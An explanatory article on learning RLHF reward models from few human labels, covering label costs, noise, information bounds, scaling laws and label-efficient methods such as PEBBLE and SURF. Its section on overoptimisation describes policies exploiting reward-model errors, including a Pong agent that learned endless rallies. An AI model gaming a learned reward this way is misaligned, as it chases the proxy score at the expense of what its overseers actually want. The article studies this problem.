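# Learning reward models from few human labels, and testing RLHF methods with synthetic feedback

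## Reward models, preference labels and why labels are scarce

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score that a programmer has defined in advance. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but would struggle to specify one, such as answering a question helpfully or making a robot do a backflip. Researchers developed it on video games and simulated robots, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one of several stages in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers look for ways to use fewer of them.

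In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself to collect more. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that assists people at home. No obvious formula captures good help, and a formula that almost does can reward behaviour that helps nobody. Having a person give every reward is impractical because, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In that paper's method, people judge a small sample of the behaviour, and a second network trained on their judgments scores the rest.

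### The training loop

The procedure has four steps.

1. The policy, meaning the system under training, produces behaviour. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt. An agent in a simulated environment moves about, and the software cuts short clips, or segments, from the recording.
2. A person compares two responses or two segments and picks the better one. That judgement is a preference label, or "label" for short.
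3. A training program fits the reward model to the labels collected so far. The reward model is a neural network that takes in a response or a segment and puts out a single score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour earns higher scores from the reward model. The new policy behaves differently, and the loop can begin again.

Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds and ran the steps in parallel. Their labellers could also declare a tie or say that they could not compare the clips, and the pairs they could not compare went unused. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than absolute scores. For language models, Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes interfaces where labellers rate how much better one response is on a scale of five or eight points.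 Developers commonly reduce this rating to a plain choice before training. The reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a number.

### From a comparison to a score

Labels say which of two things is better, and the reward model has to put out a score for each thing on its own. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

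$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) is the score of response A. For a segment, it is the sum of the scores of each moment in the clip.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.45), or about 0.69, as the predicted probability that a person will choose A. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters. A single raw score therefore has no meaning on its own, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their scores to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

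Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the collected labels as probable as possible. In practice the training program minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the person chose B, the values swap, and for a tie both are one half. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, for a choice of A and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, for a choice of B. The correction is larger when the reward model gave the label a lower probability, and a label it had predicted with confidence changes almost nothing. Here, a choice of A pushes the two scores further apart with a gradient of size 0.31, while a choice of B pushes them together with a gradient of size 0.69.

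The formula simplifies human choice in at least two ways. It implies that people stop making mistakes once one option is clearly better, but they sometimes press the wrong button however large the gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which would change the 0.69 above to 0.67 and keep every prediction below 0.95. The formula also places all options on one scale, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Kaufmann and colleagues note that such cycles may well occur in practice.

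### What a label costs

Labels were cheap in the 2017 experiments. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips, so 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing for the same run cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit.

Chatbot responses are more expensive to label, because the labeller has to read a conversation and two answers, and sometimes check facts or run code. Lambert estimates that a human label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of $1.30, calculated by dividing what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers by the number of samples it collected. That figure covers only labour and is based on 2022 costs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues,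 2025) estimates $0.10 to $0.70 for each pair annotated by the paper's own team. These are rough estimates for different kinds of work, and they show little more than that a label costs somewhere around a dollar, and much more for hard material.

These costs add up at the scale of language model training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), one of the largest recent open collections of human preferences, holds 40,476 labelled pairs. That many labels would cost about $40,000 at $1 each, or about $400,000 at $10 each. Lambert describes a contract of roughly $500,000, with data delivered over six weeks, as a smaller one. Buyers can also expect to discard much of the early batches while they and the vendor settle what the instructions mean.

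Paying annotators does not always make labelling fast. Liu and colleagues report that each pair took between 10 seconds and five minutes, and their team of fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators needed just under a minute per judgement, and about six minutes when they also had to explain their reasons.

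Two people may label the same pair of responses differently. If both chose at random, they would agree half the time. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors labelled the same 50 pairs for each of two tasks, and agreed on 80% of the pairs for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. That sample is tiny, but larger ones look similar. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of about 80% between its annotators and 60–75% in earlier work. On some questions, agreement is close to chance. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

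People also change their answers when they judge the same comparison twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge 75 comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called that response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each person has a settled preference and misreports it independently each time, a repeat rate of 68% implies that any single answer matches that preference about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

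Published figures for agreement between annotators can be higher than the agreement in the raw labels. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team kept only the three annotations closest to one another and removed annotators it did not trust. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for *HelpSteer2*'s separate set of pairwise preferences, which had three to five annotators per pair, and 0.268 for another human dataset, MultiPref. Ratings and preferences are different measurements, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but a buyer of labels should probably expect agreement nearer the lower figures before cleaning.

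Annotators departed from the consensus label on 20–23% of items in a study by He and colleagues, who argue that such departures often reflect different standards rather than error. The Bradley–Terry model treats both mistakes and sincere differences of taste as noise around one shared score. Liu and colleagues saw a possible consequence in early experiments, where reward models trained on a mixture of opposed preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting. They describe this observation as under-studied.

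### Two meanings of "synthetic feedback"

To properly test a new method for reducing the number of labels needed, a researcher would have to buy labels for each variant and each repetition. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the researcher must also build an interface, wait for answers and deal with unreliable ones, and suggest that this may explain why so many studies use simulated feedback.

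Researchers usually start with a task that already has a reward function, such as the score in a video game, and hide this ground-truth reward from the learner. When the learner needs a comparison, a program uses the ground-truth reward to choose between the options in a person's place. These labels are called synthetic feedback, and the program is called a simulated labeller. The simplest kind is an oracle, which always prefers the option with the higher ground-truth reward. Others are programmed to make mistakes, or use a large trained reward model when there is no game score. Christiano and colleagues used both an oracle and human contractors in 2017. Synthetic feedback is free and repeatable, and it lets researchers measure the finished policy against the reward that generated the labels, which is impossible with human labels.

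The same phrase now also very commonly refers to labels that an AI model produces to train a system for actual use. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early example, a language model receives a written principle and two responses and picks the response that fits the principle better. The developers then train on its choices. Lambert puts the price of such a label below one cent. Liu and colleagues trained their released reward models on 26 million pairs, most of which software had curated without further human checking.

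Below, "AI feedback" refers to labels for training a system that people will use, and "synthetic feedback" refers only to labels for experiments that test a method, where nobody uses the resulting policy. Bad labels make the product worse in the first case and lead researchers to a wrong conclusion about the method in the second.

Banerjee and colleagues found some evidence that cheap AI feedback can reduce the need for human labels. They trained language models with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly on the labels without a separate reward model, and compared human and AI labels at equal cost. AI labels brought most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars, and their results levelled off long before spending reached $13,000. Human labels became competitive on helpfulness only at that level, where they beat the best result from AI labels for two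 of the three models. On summarisation, human labels never caught up. A language model judged the results, which may have favoured AI labels.

Human labels can also improve AI ones. Liu and colleagues found that language models working alone matched human-verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective pairs. When the models had human guidance and similar human-labelled pairs to imitate, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. A modest number of careful human labels can thus improve a very large number of cheap AI labels, which is a reason to use the human labels well.

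### Overoptimisation

A reward model only approximates the true reward, so training a policy on it can reward behaviour that exploits its errors. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. In one of the 2017 experiments, an agent learning the game Pong from labels gathered only at the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. Lambert reproduces a language example from Anthropic, in which researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy on the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. Because the second model is also an approximation, the experiment shows that the two models' scores diverged, but not how the true reward changed.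 Developers commonly limit overoptimisation by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. Lambert considers the problem impossible to remove entirely because the reward is learned. Overoptimisation matters for attempts to save labels because a reward model that predicts people's choices well on ordinary behaviour may still fail on the unusual behaviour that training produces.

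Human labels are expensive, which raises the question of how to train an equally good reward model, and an equally good policy, with fewer of them. A second question is how far to trust an answer that comes from experiments in which a program did all the labelling.

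## How much one label tells, and how many are needed

A label provides little information when anyone could have predicted it. If ten people all choose a correct answer over gibberish, their labels provide less information than ten choices between two good answers. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which describes how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity, in this case the difference in reward between two responses.

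### The information in one label

Write Δ for r(A) − r(B), and p for the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that a person chooses A. Let y be 1 if the person chooses A and 0 if they choose B. The log-probability of the label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to Δ is y − p. At the true Δ the slope averages zero, and its variance is the Fisher information:

$$I(\Delta) = E\left[(y-p)^2\right] = p(1-p)$$

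A label gives the most information, 0.25, when the pair is evenly matched (p = 0.5). It gives 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

Under the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below one divided by the total information. Stanford's course materials, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, use this bound to decide which questions to ask people. Information from independent labels adds up, so 100 labels on an even pair (p = 0.5) give 25 units and a standard error of about 1/√25, or 0.2. The 95% range is then roughly ±0.4 in reward, which still covers everything from a 40% to a 60% preference for A. Halving that range takes 400 labels. At p = 0.99, 100 labels leave a standard error of about 1.

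A few labels on a lopsided pair are enough to show which response is better, but they reveal little about the size of the gap. At p = 0.9, a majority vote of three people picks the better response 97% of the time. Close pairs need many more labels. For a true difference of 0.2 (a 55% preference) and at most a 5% chance of getting the direction wrong, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives a minimum of 82 labels, and a plain majority vote needs about 270. Xing also reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements of which of two bars was closer to a target angle. One label gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Reward models need the size as well as the direction, because policy training adds up rewards and trades them off against one another.

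A reward model also applies what it learns from one pair to others. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, *Reviving The Classics* (2025) gives the information a label provides about the weights as p(1 − p) multiplied by the squared differences in features. A label on two nearly identical answers therefore provides almost no information, even though either answer is about equally likely to be preferred. Several methods for choosing which pairs to label build on this formula.

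All of this assumes that labellers respond to the whole difference in reward. Xing models a labeller who notices only part of it, so the choice depends on βΔ instead of Δ, with β below 1. The information per label then falls to β²p(1 − p), so a labeller with β = 0.5 supplies a quarter as much on an even pair. In the bar experiment, sensitivity varied sixfold between participants, so information per label at even odds varied 36-fold. An even split of votes may therefore mean that the two responses are equally good, or that one has a serious fault that few people noticed.

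Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking that more labels will not correct. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, perhaps because C's fault is obvious next to B and easy to miss next to A. A wins both of its comparisons, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels on each pair gives B the highest score, because B beats C by so much. Xing found a mild inconsistency of this general kind in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two language models. No set of scores with one score per model fit the votes exactly, but the best set lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and pooling different voters and prompts could also have caused the misfit.

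### What random mistakes cost

The figures above leave out accidental mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button. If each label flips with probability e, the chance of recording A becomes p′ = e + (1 − 2e)p, and the information in the label becomes

$$I_e(\Delta) = \frac{(1-2e)^2\,[p(1-p)]^2}{p'(1-p')}$$

At even odds p′ stays at one half, and the expression reduces to (1 − 2e)²/4. Reaching the same precision then takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. A 10% flip rate costs 1.6 times as many, a 25% rate costs four times as many, and a 40% rate costs 25 times as many. For lopsided pairs the cost is higher still:

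| Chance of choosing A | Information per label | Standard error after 100 labels | Extra labels needed if 25% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 4 times as many |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 9 times as many |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1.0 | 77 times as many |

At p = 0.99, one person in a hundred chooses B, and we estimate the size of the gap from how often that happens. Random flips add about 25 false votes for B per hundred, which makes the real one hard to detect.

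Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, obtained the same factor for a complete policy. They corrected the training loss of direct preference optimisation for a known flip rate e, and proved that the corrected method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would with clean labels for the same guarantee. The proof assumes a simple class of policies and data that cover the relevant features. In one test, the policy learned to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the ground-truth reward. When they flipped 40% of the labels in a set of 10,000 training pairs, average reward with the ordinary loss fell from 0.99 to 0.88, while the corrected loss kept it at 0.99. By the formula, those 10,000 noisy labels were worth about 400 clean ones, so the task probably needed only a few hundred clean labels.

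Label noise tends to shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores before it changes their order. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped up to half the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preferences. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved at 16% swapped labels for one model and 33% for another. The formula gives a halfway point of 25% for close pairs, which is between the two. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss this damage.

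*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for noisy labels. Replacing half the training labels with random ones, which reverses about a quarter of the choices, lowered a benchmark score from 0.843 to 0.757. Both experiments kept the number of labels fixed, so they don't show how many extra labels would make up for the noise.

The flip rate for human labellers is hard to establish. If the 20% error rate implied by the earlier retest figures came entirely from random flips, 2.8 times as many labels would be needed. But some of the inconsistency came from close pairs, where the Bradley–Terry model already predicts disagreement, so the true multiplier is probably smaller.

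### Guarantees for linear rewards

The calculations so far concern one pair at a time. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a whole reward model, in the simplified case where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. In a language model, these could be the numbers in the network's last internal layer, with everything below that layer frozen. Zhu and colleagues fitted the weights θ in the usual way. Leaving out a small regularisation term, they proved that with probability 1 − δ the error after n labels satisfies

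$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

Here θ* is the true set of weights, C is a constant, and γ is p(1 − p) for a pair whose rewards differ by the largest single reward the assumptions allow. The error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many. More features or more extreme rewards also increase the number of labels needed.

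The subscript Σ means that errors are weighted by how much the compared responses differed along each combination of features, so the guarantee applies only to what the data cover. If every comparison was between two answers of the same length, for example, the labels contain no information about the reward for length, and errors in that reward don't count toward the measured error. A policy trained on that reward model may still start writing very long answers, and the bound doesn't limit the reward model's error on them.

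Zhu and colleagues showed that this problem can persist however many labels a developer collects. They constructed a case with four possible actions in which a policy that picks the highest estimated reward falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of labels above one. An action that appears in few comparisons can receive a high estimate by chance, and the policy will then choose it. In the same case, the shortfall of a pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. This method scores each policy using the least favourable set of reward weights that is consistent with the labels, which penalises behaviour that the data barely cover.

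The guarantee for the pessimistic policy weakens when the comparisons cover little of the best policy's behaviour, and Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this dependence in the worst case. They also see the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy as a practical substitute for pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to the responses that people have compared.

### Reward range and online methods

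One way to improve coverage is online collection, where people label the current policy's outputs during training. Until recently, the theoretical bounds on the number of labels needed for this approach grew exponentially with R, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential scaling to the same p(1 − p). Labels give a direct estimate of the probability that one response beats another. The older proofs convert an error in that probability into an error in reward by dividing by the slope of the logistic curve, which is p(1 − p). In the worst case this multiplies the error by about e^R, where R is the range of rewards, or roughly 150 for a range of 5 and 22,000 for a range of 10. Error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so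 the number needed grows with the square of that factor.

Some online methods also lose information through their choice of opponent, because they compare the current policy's response with one from the starting policy. Once the current policy has improved, it wins nearly every comparison, even when its response is mediocre, so the labels no longer indicate how to improve it further.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, makes two changes. First, it encourages the policy to try responses that might have a high probability of beating the opponent, whereas earlier methods looked for responses that might have a high reward. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1 however wide the range of rewards is. Second, it trains in about R stages and uses the policy from each stage as the opponent in the next.

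The second change removes the exponential. Chen and colleagues proved that when a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by no more than 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability. The starting policy may be too weak an opponent to meet that condition, but each stage still produces a policy that is better by a fixed amount, so about R stages are enough.

The resulting bound is proportional to dR⁷/ε², where d measures the complexity of the preferences and ε is the permitted shortfall. It still grows quickly with the range R. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is about 10 million when R is 10, compared with about 485 million for e^(2R). When R is 5, e^(2R) is smaller than R⁷. The improvement therefore matters mainly when some responses are overwhelmingly better than others, as with questions that have one correct answer.

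In experiments, SE-POPO's advantage was small. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for three rounds, using labels from a reward model. SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for one with no deliberate exploration. A separate test supported their account of opponents, because when the second response always came from the starting policy, the rewards of the trained model's outputs barely changed between the second and third rounds.

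Later work suggests that the exponential was more than a weakness in the proofs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a case in which an earlier type of exploration has a constant probability of missing a crucial response for exponentially many rounds. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) gives a bound for a method with no exploration bonus that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but still contains a factor of e^(2η), where η is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy is weaker.

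### How much reward the labels can buy

The bounds above concern how quickly a method approaches the best policy. A developer with a fixed budget might instead ask how much improvement M labels can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

K is the divergence budget, a limit on how far training may move the policy from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. For best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N responses and the reward model picks one, the conventional value of K is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 8.0 for 8,192.

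The theory treats training as a selection problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, and their true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction q of the pool is suitable for any given prompt. The starting policy picks without any knowledge of the rewards, and the trained policy can use M comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proved that the trained policy's average gain is at most

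$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways.

**The divergence budget.** Under the starting policy, the gain X averages zero, and the average of e^(tX) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. A standard inequality states that the average of any quantity under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under the old policy. Applying it to tX gives

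$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that stays close to its starting point can gain at most this much, however good the labels are.

**The number of labels.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. Only about 2qM of the compared responses suit a given prompt. A policy that knew their rewards exactly could at best choose the highest, and the highest of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Replacing N with 1 + 2qM gives the second limit. The limit also holds for noisy labels, since it already allows for exact knowledge of the rewards.

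The bound is close to the best possible. Aouad and colleagues constructed a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses. Ranking these responses by their share of wins and selecting the best suitable one gives a gain within a factor of √2 of the bound when M and K are large.

### Testing the law

The experiment follows a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which a large "gold" reward model provides labels in place of people. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, then trained "proxy" reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of those labels. They used each proxy to score 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, gradually increased the optimisation pressure, and recorded the highest gold reward reached. They tested both best-of-N and a reweighting method that makes high-scoring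 responses more likely and approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

They fitted four formulas, each with two free parameters, to the peak rewards. The table gives R², the share of variation each formula explains, for four of the ten conditions.

| Proxy and labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
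| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root over this range. They distinguish √(log M) from log M much less clearly. The difference between those two was statistically significant for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but not for the smallest proxy. Either formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 labels raises √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6, and another rise of the same size would take about 1.2 billion labels.

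For the noisy condition, the researchers drew each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always preferring the response with the higher gold reward. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The square-root-log formula still fitted well, though less tightly, but the researchers did not test the largest proxy with noisy labels. The 1/(1 − 2e)² rule does not apply directly here, because the changes were mostly to close pairs rather than random. The law does suggest why noise might do limited harm to the final policy, since even a fourfold loss of effective labels lowers log M by only 1.4.

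Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the larger training sets also contained more prompts, from two in the smallest set to 1,000 in the largest. The gains may therefore come partly from a wider variety of prompts, and a developer who collects more labels on the same prompts might see a different curve.

### When to stop training

When labels are few, log(qM) is small, so the law implies that developers should stop training early. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget that grows in line with log(qM). A smaller budget misses possible gains, while a larger one risks overoptimisation without adding any achievable gain. With a tenth as many labels, the budget should fall by log 10, or about 2.3. In best-of-N sampling, where the divergence K is close to log N − 1, this means choosing from about a tenth as many responses.

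The rule is more useful for setting relative budgets than absolute ones, because nobody knows q for a real task. A developer could find the best stopping point at one label count and use the rule to adjust it for other counts. The support for this adjustment is mostly theoretical, since the reported fits are for the height of the peak reward, not the divergence at which it occurred.

Aouad and colleagues did not test the law on human labels, whose errors may be systematic, as in Xing's model of inattention. They also did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, since both of their methods select or reweight responses from an unchanged language model. They did not test adaptive collection either. Their theory assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing the rewards, and in the experiment they fixed all the pairs in advance. Labels on the outputs of an improving policy could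 concentrate on responses that the starting policy would almost never produce, and the law may not hold for those responses.

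## Getting more out of each label

Aouad and colleagues assumed in their proof that a label on one response gives no information about any other. Real responses and behaviours resemble one another, so a reward model can learn more from the same labels if it starts with information about which similarities matter. This information can come from earlier training, unlabelled behaviour, other tasks or a rough formula for the reward. Each source can reduce the number of labels needed if it suits the task, but several can hurt learning if they are a poor match.

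### Starting from a pretrained model

A chatbot's reward model can have billions of adjustable weights, far more than a few thousand comparisons could set from scratch, so developers start from a language model that has already learned from ordinary text. This backbone turns each response into a list of numbers, often several thousand, and many of them already vary with qualities people care about, such as whether the answer addresses the question.

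If developers freeze the backbone, they only need the labels to fit the small scoring layer on top (the "head"), which is the linear case that Zhu and colleagues analysed. Developers usually train the backbone too, but they still start from useful features instead of random ones.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model for answers about images without human preference labels. They froze Qwen3-VL, an open model that processes images and text, and attached a linear head to one of its layers. They paired captions from the web with altered copies and trained the head to score the originals higher. They used labelled data only to choose which layer to read from. An intermediate layer beat the last layer by 5.8 points. With a 32-billion-parameter backbone, the reward model matched or beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three benchmarks,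 using about a thousandth of the computation needed for fine-tuning.

The weakness of this approach is that the automatic comparisons determine what the reward model learns to reward. Li and colleagues trained two heads on separate halves of the same data. The heads tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

Other projects add a training stage between language-model pretraining and training on labels. *GRAM* (2025) first trains the reward model on unlabelled data, though far less than is used to pretrain a language model. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that first learns to distinguish the outputs of different policies. This project still involved a large labelling effort. Its developers fine-tuned the model on 150,000 examples in which company staff ranked three responses to a prompt, which gives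 450,000 pairs, about 11 times as many as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

### Exploring first and reusing old behaviour

Reward models for simulated robots have usually started from random weights, so researchers tried to reduce the number of labels needed by using the agent's own unlabelled behaviour. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed PEBBLE, the method most later work builds on, to fix two kinds of waste in the 2017 procedure.

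The first concerns the earliest questions. An untrained agent moves at random, so a labeller sees two clips of a robot twitching and has little basis for a choice. Even a correct answer carries little information, because the clips hardly differ in any feature that matters. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore for 10,000 time steps before anyone labels anything. During this phase, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

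$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here s is the current state and s^(k) is its k-th nearest neighbour among all the states the agent has visited so far. The reward is high when s is far from those states, so the first clips show a wide range of movement.

The second kind of waste is failing to reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues used "on-policy" algorithms, which learn only from what the current policy has just done. "Off-policy" algorithms store past behaviour and learn from it repeatedly, but the stored rewards come from earlier, worse versions of the reward model. PEBBLE recalculates every stored reward each time the reward model changes, so a new label can improve what the agent learns from its whole history.

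PEBBLE, given 1,400 labels from an oracle, did as well on three locomotion tasks as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm. It did worse than that algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more labels than PEBBLE had. The two methods differ in several ways, but in a separate test on a four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues added the two ideas one at a time. Recalculating the rewards brought a large improvement, and exploration improved the result further.

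They also provided labels themselves, teaching a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 labels and a four-legged one to wave a front leg with 200. Each behaviour took them at most an hour. The benchmarks have no reward function for these behaviours, so the evidence is videos.

Exploration helps less when the task involves handling objects, since an agent can reach many new positions without touching a drawer handle. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) found that exploration brought no large improvement on such tasks and left it out. The paper also points out that PEBBLE needed 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer, which would take 25 hours at the 2017 labelling speed.

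### Pseudo-labels

After a few hundred labels, a reward model can predict the outcome of many comparisons that nobody has made. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added some of these predictions to PEBBLE's training data as if they were labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw pairs of clips from the agent's stored behaviour, about ten for every labelled pair.
2. Ask the reward model which clip in each pair is better, and discard the pair unless the predicted probability exceeds a threshold of 0.99 (0.999 on some tasks).
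3. Record the predicted winner as a pseudo-label.
4. Cut both clips in each pair to the same random length, starting at a random point in each, and keep the label unchanged. This applies to real labels and pseudo-labels alike.
5. Train the reward model on both sets together.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a threshold of 0.99 means that the total rewards of the two clips differ by at least 4.6. A pseudo-label on such a pair changes the reward model very little, because the gradient has a size of at most 0.01. But there are many pseudo-labels, and each one reinforces the model's existing prediction. The cropping in step 4 assumes that a person would make the same choice if the clips were cut slightly differently. This is reasonable for a steady walk, but less so for a clip in which the robot falls over in the last few frames.

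On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF used 400 labels to match training on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. On a walking task, SURF's gain was largest with 50 or 100 labels, and both pseudo-labels and cropping contributed to it. Lowering the pseudo-label threshold to 0.95 made the results worse. All of the labels came from an oracle.

Pseudo-labels do the most damage when the reward model is confident and wrong, because training then reinforces the error. More pseudo-labels would average out random flips, but not these errors, which are all in the same direction. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested SURF with ten labels per task in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, so the agent could not act on a mistaken reward and produce new clips that would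 expose the mistake. The table compares SURF with training on the ten labels alone, with VOTP (their proposed method), and with training on the true reward. The first three rows give a normalised score and the last two a success rate in per cent.

| Task | Ten labels only | SURF | VOTP | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 89.1 | 65.5 | 105.7 | 104.5 |
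| Walker, medium-replay | 32.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 |
| Opening a door | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| Sliding a plate | 15.2 | 23.2 | 57.6 | 56.0 |

On both hopper datasets, SURF did worse than training without pseudo-labels. Luu and colleagues think inaccurate pseudo-labels are the likely cause. The worst failure in the table is in the first row, where the labels came from people. A program produced the labels in the other rows.

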